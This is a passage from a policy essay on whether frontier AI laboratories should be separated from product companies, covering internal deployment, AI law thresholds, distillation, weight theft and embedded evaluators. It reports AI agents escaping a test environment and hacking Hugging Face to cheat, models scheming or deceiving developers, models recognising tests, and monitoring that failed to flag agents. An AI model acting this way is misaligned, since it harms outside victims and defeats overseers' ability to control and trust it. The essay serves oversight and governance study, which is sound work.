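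A licence could give the laboratory better material by requiring the seller to pass on recent conversations from customers who agree, with personal details removed. But the material would be incomplete. OpenAI left business accounts and the programs that outside developers build on its models out of its main study, and a seller might well have to do the same.

A laboratory can also learn from how its own employees use its models. OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions in which staff had used a coding agent, to predict how a newer agent would behave inside the company. A laboratory that sells nothing could use this method too, although AI researchers are unlikely to ask a model for the kind of personal advice that mattered in the GPT-4o case.

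### How much reaches the public now

How much the public would lose depends on how much companies tell it now, which may be little. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as medicine and finance.

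Company research increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed models, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or invented facts. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have financial and reputational reasons to play down problems in products they sell. If so, a laboratory with no product might publish more freely.

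The universities sell no AI products, yet their figure was only 6 percent. This is probably largely because they lack data, since companies keep the records of what users ask and how models respond. A laboratory without access to the seller's records would be in much the same position.

The 4 percent figure probably understates what companies know and disclose. Keyword searches can miss relevant papers, and the sample left out system cards, which are the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. The sample also ended just before the GPT-4o update and more than a year before OpenAI published its work on replaying conversations. Even so, selling a model doesn't oblige a company to share what it learns about the model's effects. A rule giving outside researchers access to usage records, which Strauss and colleagues recommend, could help the public more than either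 splitting the companies or keeping them whole.

### Models that never leave the building

If a laboratory sells nothing, outsiders may know very little about its most powerful models, even if it uses them every day. It has no customers to complain about the models in public and no launches that would prompt it to publish a system card.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two main dangers. The first is loss of control. A company might use a model to automate AI research without knowing that the model was scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The model would have access to computing power and to the work of building its successors, and might even replace the safety researchers who were supposed to catch it. The second is that a company whose models rapidly improved one another could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

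The report warns that models used internally may have fewer safeguards and more permission to act than the versions sold to customers. It recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who may use the strongest systems, and set up a board and a team to oversee them. It also recommends that companies tell selected staff and government agencies what the systems can do, and agree on emergency plans with governments. A separate laboratory could adopt all of these measures without having a product, but doing so would be voluntary unless the law required it.

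By October 2026 this was already a practical concern. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies may not have been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, in *'We can't trust them completely'*). He said this may have contributed to some of that year's incidents but did not name any.

In the best-known incident, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, to cheat on the test. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off for the test, and its report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies during testing had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI disclosed another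 escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

Developers sometimes have a reason to switch safeguards off, because they learn little from testing a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. That reason does not reduce the harm to the people it attacks. These models harmed outsiders before or apart from any sale, so a rule separating research from products would not have prevented that harm.

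OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products, so the incidents cannot show whether a separate laboratory would do better or worse. A laboratory without customers would face less pressure to hurry, but it might never build the filters and monitoring that a seller needs. Both companies had working safeguards they could have switched on. An independent laboratory would have to pay for equivalent protection out of its research budget, with no customers asking for it.

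Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack partly because the victim disclosed it. If an agent quietly altered its own laboratory's research, there would be no outside victim to report it, and the public would depend on the laboratory, its staff or the law to find out.

### Which laws would still apply

Some of the main AI laws apply when a model is sold and others when it is trained, which matters greatly for a laboratory without products.

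The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI that is placed on the market. A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and give companies that build products with it the information they need. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

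Licensing a model to a European product company counts as placing it on the market, so the Act would cover a laboratory that does this. The laboratory may be able to avoid this through its contract. Under European Commission guidelines published in 2025, if a laboratory clearly excludes use in the EU and a licensee sells a product built on the model there anyway, the licensee takes on the developer's duties. The licensee would then be responsible for a model it did not train and may not understand well.

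A laboratory that never releases its model would mostly fall outside the Act. The law exempts models made and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. According to an explanatory passage, the duties for models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a laboratory used a secret model to build a second model that it licensed to others, lawyers could argue over whether the secret model was essential to the product.

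They could also argue over how much testing the Act covers. Its section on systemic risk mentions risks from a model's development, and assessing those only after release would make little sense. But the exemption for testing before release is broad. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a simulated test and attacks another company does not fit that description well.

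California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, or begins to. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. They must also publish a report on each new model when they make it available to others, including by licensing it.

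The law puts heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal use of their models. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. A large integrated company therefore cannot avoid these duties by using a model only internally.

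A split could release a frontier developer from the heavier duties that apply above a revenue threshold. Suppose a company trains a frontier model and earns $2 billion a year from it, well over the threshold. It then splits into two companies with different owners, a laboratory that receives 20 percent of sales and a product company that makes the sales. The laboratory's revenue is $400 million, which is under the threshold. The product company's revenue is far above it, but that company is not a frontier developer because it has not trained a frontier model. Neither company has the heavier duties, although the same people may be doing the same work on the same model.

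A frontier laboratory funded by licensing fees would probably need much more than $500 million a year to pay for its chips, which would put it above California's revenue threshold. A laboratory funded by investment could more easily stay below the threshold, because investment is not revenue. Safe Superintelligence or Discovery Loop could train a frontier model and use it internally without having to tell California how it assesses the danger, as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million and no larger company controlled it.

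The research organization would still have to report critical incidents, but California defines these narrowly. They include catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, so a break-in that injured nobody might not count. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

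New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was originally better suited to covering laboratories without revenue. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of income. It also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for training and testing. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53, including its $500 million revenue threshold. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. But the New York Act applies only to models with some connection to the state, so it might not cover an out-of-state laboratory that released nothing.

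The table compares these laws with a proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, which would use a developer's spending as the trigger.

| Rule | What triggers the main duties | Laboratory that only licenses | Laboratory that never releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Covered, unless its licence clearly excludes the EU | Mostly exempt |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Covered; heavier duties only above the revenue line | Incident reports and staff protection; rules on internal use only above the revenue line |
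| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same, with a link to New York | Much the same | Much the same, if the model has a link to New York |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development | Covered | Covered |

### Regulating the developer as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the law to large developers and all their risky activities, with less emphasis on individual models or uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A spending threshold is harder to avoid than a revenue threshold, because a laboratory that sells nothing still cannot easily train frontier models without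 spending money.

They argue in part that the amount of computing used in training is a poor sign of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ line. Models of this kind also improve when they have more time to think about a question, and a limit on training does not cover that extra computing. Regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate training data. Developers would have reason to arrange their work to keep each model just below the limit.

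Some dangers do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that monitors such problems. A developer might also use a powerful model internally to trade in financial markets, where the risks would depend on the developer's other systems and staff. Rules about sales would not cover most of these dangers. If rules applied only once a dangerous ability was found, developers could avoid them by not looking for it.

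Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, but they favour at least some form of disclosure. For example, a developer might have to report regularly whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. The public or a government agency would then learn about models the developer never released. But the reports would be only as good as the developer's tests, which are becoming harder to interpret.

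Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try to avoid the threshold by dividing research spending among several corporations. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as banking law's tests for whether companies are under common control. Since only a few companies work at the frontier, such attempts should be easy to spot. The proposal would still miss dangerous models from smaller developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

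After a genuine split, the laboratory would remain covered because of its own spending, but a separately owned product company that did little research would not. That company might run the filters, receive the complaints and keep a copy of the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves argue that safety often depends less on a model than on the systems and processes around it, and some of those would belong to the product company. A law for separated companies would therefore need a second trigger, such as serving a frontier model to many people. It would also need to require the product company to report what it sees to both the laboratory and the regulator.

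## Would separation slow the spread of dangerous capabilities?

Dangerous capabilities can spread from the laboratory that developed them in many ways. Customers can train another model on the original model's answers. Thieves can copy the weights from the laboratory or from a company licensed to hold them. Researchers publish their methods, change jobs or start rival organizations, and contractors and suppliers see parts of the work. A laboratory that sells nothing would prevent some of this spread, but one that licenses its models could make other kinds more likely.

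### Copying a model through its answers

Distilling a model doesn't require breaking into its developer's systems. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

Three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek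 employees had got around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, and in September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba had not answered questions from the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that, in an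 earlier statement, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, but outsiders cannot check its records. The public case against Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is weaker. Researchers complained of a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*), and OpenAI's president would not confirm that the model was distilled (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as an argument for them. Large-scale copying probably happened, but it is harder to say how much it helped.

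The best estimate comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It concludes, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation could make computing go several times further, but probably not ten times, for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Distillation needs only a modest amount of text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

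Distillation copies some abilities better than others. A small model distilled from R1 scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 percent on a test of advanced science, where R1 scored 71.5. Dangers that depend on broad scientific knowledge may therefore spread more slowly through distillation than those that depend on a narrow skill. Anthropic considers it unlikely that illicit copies would keep the original model's safeguards.

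A laboratory with no outside users closes this channel completely, but one that licenses its model to other companies leaves it open and may find it harder to monitor. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across many accounts, some of which reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. If three companies sold the same model, each would see only its own part of a campaign. Each would also earn money from the copier's traffic, while the laboratory would bear much of the loss from a new competitor. The licence would have to require the sellers to pool their records, which customers and privacy regulators might resist.

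### Stolen weights and second copies

Stealing a model's weights is worse than distilling it because the thief gets the whole model. The developer then has no more control over the copy than if it had published the weights, which creates an irreversible risk of misuse if the model is dangerous, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

Serving millions of customers means running copies of a model's weights in many data centers. A research-only laboratory could keep the weights on fewer machines and give fewer people access to them. But it would have to pay for its own security. DeepMind can draw on Google's security staff, and a small independent laboratory might protect its weights less well than Google does, even with fewer copies to protect.

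Licensing can cancel the advantage of separation. Suppose that any organization holding the weights has a 5 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year, and that thefts are independent. Giving a copy to one licensee raises the chance of at least one theft from 5 percent to about 10 percent, and giving copies to four raises it to about 23 percent. If a single licensee has poor security and a 15 percent chance of theft, the total is about 19 percent, and the laboratory's own precautions cannot bring it below 15 percent.

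The main difficulty with the OpenAI–Microsoft model of separation is that more than one organization has to protect the same weights. Microsoft's licence covers the weights, and OpenAI may now license its technology to others as well. An integrated company also runs many copies, but one security team is responsible for all of them. Separation by licence probably makes theft more likely unless the laboratory hosts the model itself and sends licensees only its outputs.

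On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device would have captured plans and conversations. A separate laboratory would have the same secrets to protect, and one that licensed its technology to another company would share some of those secrets with that company's executives.

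In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under twelve hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty program, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

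A laboratory without customers would have had no customer details to lose, but it would still have had a payroll and internal messages that might discuss research. A single company can keep its most sensitive systems separate from its business systems. The agents got into the business systems but, by Anthropic's account, did not reach the weights. That is consistent with effective internal separation, although nobody has said publicly how hard the agents tried to go further.

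### Contractors and suppliers

The Cathedral intrusion came through a supplier's software, and criminals also attack through suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another case, thieves spent about three weeks using a stolen access key for an AI service to attack other organizations.

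A research-only laboratory would issue no access keys to customers and would need fewer suppliers, since it would have no billing, advertising or customer support. It would still need chips, and renting them would mean trusting a cloud provider. Under a licence, the product company and its suppliers would also be outside organizations with connections to the laboratory's systems. Work that used to pass between colleagues would then pass between companies that know less about each other's security.

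### Publication

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies have since become more guarded about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI, to protect its competitive position.

The profit motive slows the spread of capabilities because a laboratory funded by sales has less reason to publish its research than one that depends on grants and scientific reputation. Some plans for independent research, such as the proposed AGI Trust, would also publish model weights. Separation would therefore spread more capabilities through publication unless the research laboratory's charter or a law restricted what it could publish.

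Keeping methods secret also has limits. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other laboratories trained their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. People are more willing to spend money trying something once they know it works. To slow the spread, a laboratory would have to hide its successes as well as its methods, which is hard to reconcile with public oversight.

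### People who leave, and people who were only listening

In the summer of 2015, DeepMind's founders explained their plans to a group of outside advisers on AI safety, hoping to win allies for their approach. The group met at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By December, Musk had helped to found a competitor, OpenAI, and he and Hoffman were among its first backers.

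The story is not an entirely clear case of leakage. Emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Sam Altman suggested an alternative to Google's AI effort to Musk in May 2015, before the meeting. The advisers also left without any code or weights. At most they learned how serious DeepMind was and how far it thought it could get, which may have made a rival seem more urgent. DeepMind sold almost nothing at the time, so a lack of products did not protect it. The advisers were at the meeting because of safety, and any board or evaluator with ties to a competitor poses the same risk.

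Anthropic's founders took much more technical knowledge with them. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and could build another without its weights. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. OpenAI was still close to being a licensing laboratory when they left, and that arrangement did nothing to keep them. It may even have helped drive them away, because Microsoft's veto had undercut Amodei's main safety demand.

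In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Shazeer co-led Gemini and co-invented the transformer, and Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals recruited aggressively, being behind was frustrating, and shares in a company about to go public could make them very rich.

A laboratory without products might keep researchers who dislike how their employer uses their work. But it would struggle to match an offer of shares, especially if it were public or nonprofit. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and suspects that pay is one reason most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. A public laboratory that paid civil-service salaries could lose the people it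 trained to the companies it was meant to restrain.

### How many months are at stake?

Researchers can measure how quickly capabilities spread by how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects a series of findings on the general gap, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's tests cover hacking, as does a separate index described in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

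| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
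| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap depends on release dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 only because another 29 days had passed. The two hacking estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI's earlier measurements, of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, suggest the gap had been shrinking.

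The models that arrive at the end of these months are already dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

All the estimates start from the day a closed model became available to the public. A research-only laboratory would delay or prevent that release, and would also deprive followers of the model's answers to train on. Losing those answers could slow followers substantially. Suppose distillation makes a follower's computing three times as effective, and the follower's effective computing (more chips combined with better methods) grows tenfold a year. Without distillation, the follower would need nearly six more months to reach the same level, or about eight if distillation makes its computing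 five times as effective. A gap of four months would become one of ten to twelve. The growth rate is only an assumption, and followers could still copy published ideas and hire people, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

It also assumes that every leading developer stops selling. If one laboratory withdraws from the market while a rival two months behind it keeps selling, followers can learn from the rival's model, so the withdrawal delays them by about two months. Followers adjust quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

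A longer gap isn't necessarily safer, either. AISI values the gap because defenders who can use the strongest closed models have time to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A model that never leaves its laboratory doesn't help them prepare. Giving a few trusted defenders early access would help, and would expose the model far less than a general release. An integrated company can already do this, though it gives up some revenue in the meantime.

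### More laboratories, more leaks

Critics of spin-offs also object that every new laboratory is another target for theft and another employer for people who know the methods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop were all founded by people who wanted to work outside an existing company, and most of the founders brought knowledge from one. In the race models, adding teams can also make every team less careful.

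A legally required split wouldn't add laboratories at first. The danger is that the product companies would later start building their own models, since a company that depends on a single laboratory has good reason to want an alternative. Microsoft was licensing OpenAI's technology when it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Its 2025 agreement with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI itself.

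Independence might also remove a reason for founding rivals. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and their case would have been weaker if DeepMind had won the independence it later sought. But Musk's emails show he distrusted DeepMind as well as Google, so he might have helped found OpenAI anyway.

To separate research from deployment without increasing the number of frontier developers, lawmakers would have to ban the product companies from training frontier models. That ban would be fairly simple to enforce as long as training needs enormous numbers of chips. Stopping researchers from leaving the laboratory to start another one would be much harder, and most democracies would be reluctant to try.

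## Would it be enough to make only the safety work independent?

Lawmakers could make a smaller change than a split by keeping research and products in one company and taking only the safety work out of its managers' control. Part of that work is checking whether a particular company's models and safeguards are sound, and the rest is research into making any model safer. Checkers need access to the company's internal information, while researchers need capable models and computing power but can often do without the company's secrets.

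### Four organizations outside the developers

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organization in December 2023. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers also give it access to models and free tokens to run them.

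Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests AI models for scheming. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, and it now has a product team and offers a tool called Watcher. AI developers are likely customers for such tools, so Apollo has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Auditors once had a similar conflict. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but no such rule applies to AI evaluators.

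Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, started the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. LawZero mainly builds its own technology. Its planned "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing goals of its own, and could be used to check whether another AI system's next action would be dangerous.

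Britain's AISI grew out of a government taskforce, chaired by Ian Hogarth, that started with £100 million of public money in 2023. Because taxpayers fund AISI, it doesn't depend on the companies for money, but it still answers to ministers, who may want those companies to invest in Britain.

| | Funding | Access to frontier models | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
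| METR | Donations, plus free tokens from developers | By agreement with each company | Yes, with redactions | None |
| Apollo Research | Grants at first; it can now also sell products and shares | By agreement with each company | Yes, with redactions | None |
| LawZero | Mostly donations | Builds its own system | Yes | None |
| AISI | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | Yes, but withholds sensitive details | None |

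Developers sometimes consult organizations that cannot stop them from releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in 2025 Apollo found more strategic deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 than in any frontier model it had studied before. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, and Anthropic released a later one in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model so often recognized that it was being tested, and Anthropic still released the model.

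Both tests came late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider testing only the model doesn't see.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

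In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued for working at the frontier on the grounds that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. Weak models argue too badly to show whether debate works. Anthropic admitted that building frontier models for this purpose might speed up the development of the technology it fears.

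The 2026 forum essay *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* adds that researchers who study the inside of a model need its weights, copies saved during training and a lot of computing power, most of which the developers have. A developer can also see patterns of attack across all its customers.

Bengio gave safety-minded staff the opposite advice on October 8, 2026, in an article titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The forum essay cites a related worry from the researcher Bilal Chughtai. He thinks one employee is unlikely to restrain a company with so much revenue and power at stake, and that the company may use the employee's work to look safer than it is.

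The two sides disagree mostly about whether safety staff change what companies do. Anthropic's point about access is weaker than it was in 2023, because anyone can now download a model that is only three or four months behind the best closed ones. An outside researcher with enough chips can study its internals without a developer's permission.

Theoretical work needs even less. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that aims to define safety properties precisely and design systems that provably have them, as cryptographers did for secret messages. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to do so. RESI plans to use frontier AI agents to write and check its proofs, so it would lose a valuable tool if the leading developers stopped selling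 access.

Outsiders cannot learn from a downloaded model how OpenAI trains its own models or whether Anthropic's monitoring works. People who follow Bengio's advice could continue much of their research, but they could no longer check their former employer. If the most cautious employees leave first, those who remain may also be quicker to approve a release.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is supposed to combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some information relevant to its safety work because it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information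 and report their conclusions.

Under the terms announced on October 15, six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories.

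METR published its first results under this kind of access three weeks later. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff and AI use. It took no payment (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the team.

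METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers its conclusion without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic redacted that evidence to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since an account of how one company doubled its pace could help rivals do the same. METR could at least tell readers how much was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

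METR also compared Anthropic's published risk report with the unpublished version. The published report, from August, estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the unpublished version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

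In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, but still agreed with its conclusion because other evidence supported it.

METR has therefore shown that it will criticize Anthropic in public. But in both cases it agreed that the danger was low, so neither case shows what would happen if METR thought a model was dangerous and Anthropic wanted to sell it.

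In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would probably disqualify METR.

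METR has been open about the pressure to stay on good terms with developers. In early 2026 it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their companies' knowledge or permission. It found that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the assessment without the public learning of it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment.

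Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR has much less power than these examiners, because a bank cannot legally remove them and their agency can order it to change its practices. But METR can tell the public more, because American bank examiners' reports are confidential.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman made a similar pledge of employee-level access on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, each with its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

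| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
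| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks, unpaid |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published detailed conditions for its pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the reasoning the models write before answering. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

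Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which the public has the fewest other ways to learn about. One of Apollo's two reports will cover internal deployment, which may partly fill the gap.

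These terms are still better than the previous year's. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI also offered all of them payment that didn't depend on their results, which some declined.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Such help may do more for safety than another critical report, but a company that helps repair a model should not also certify it.

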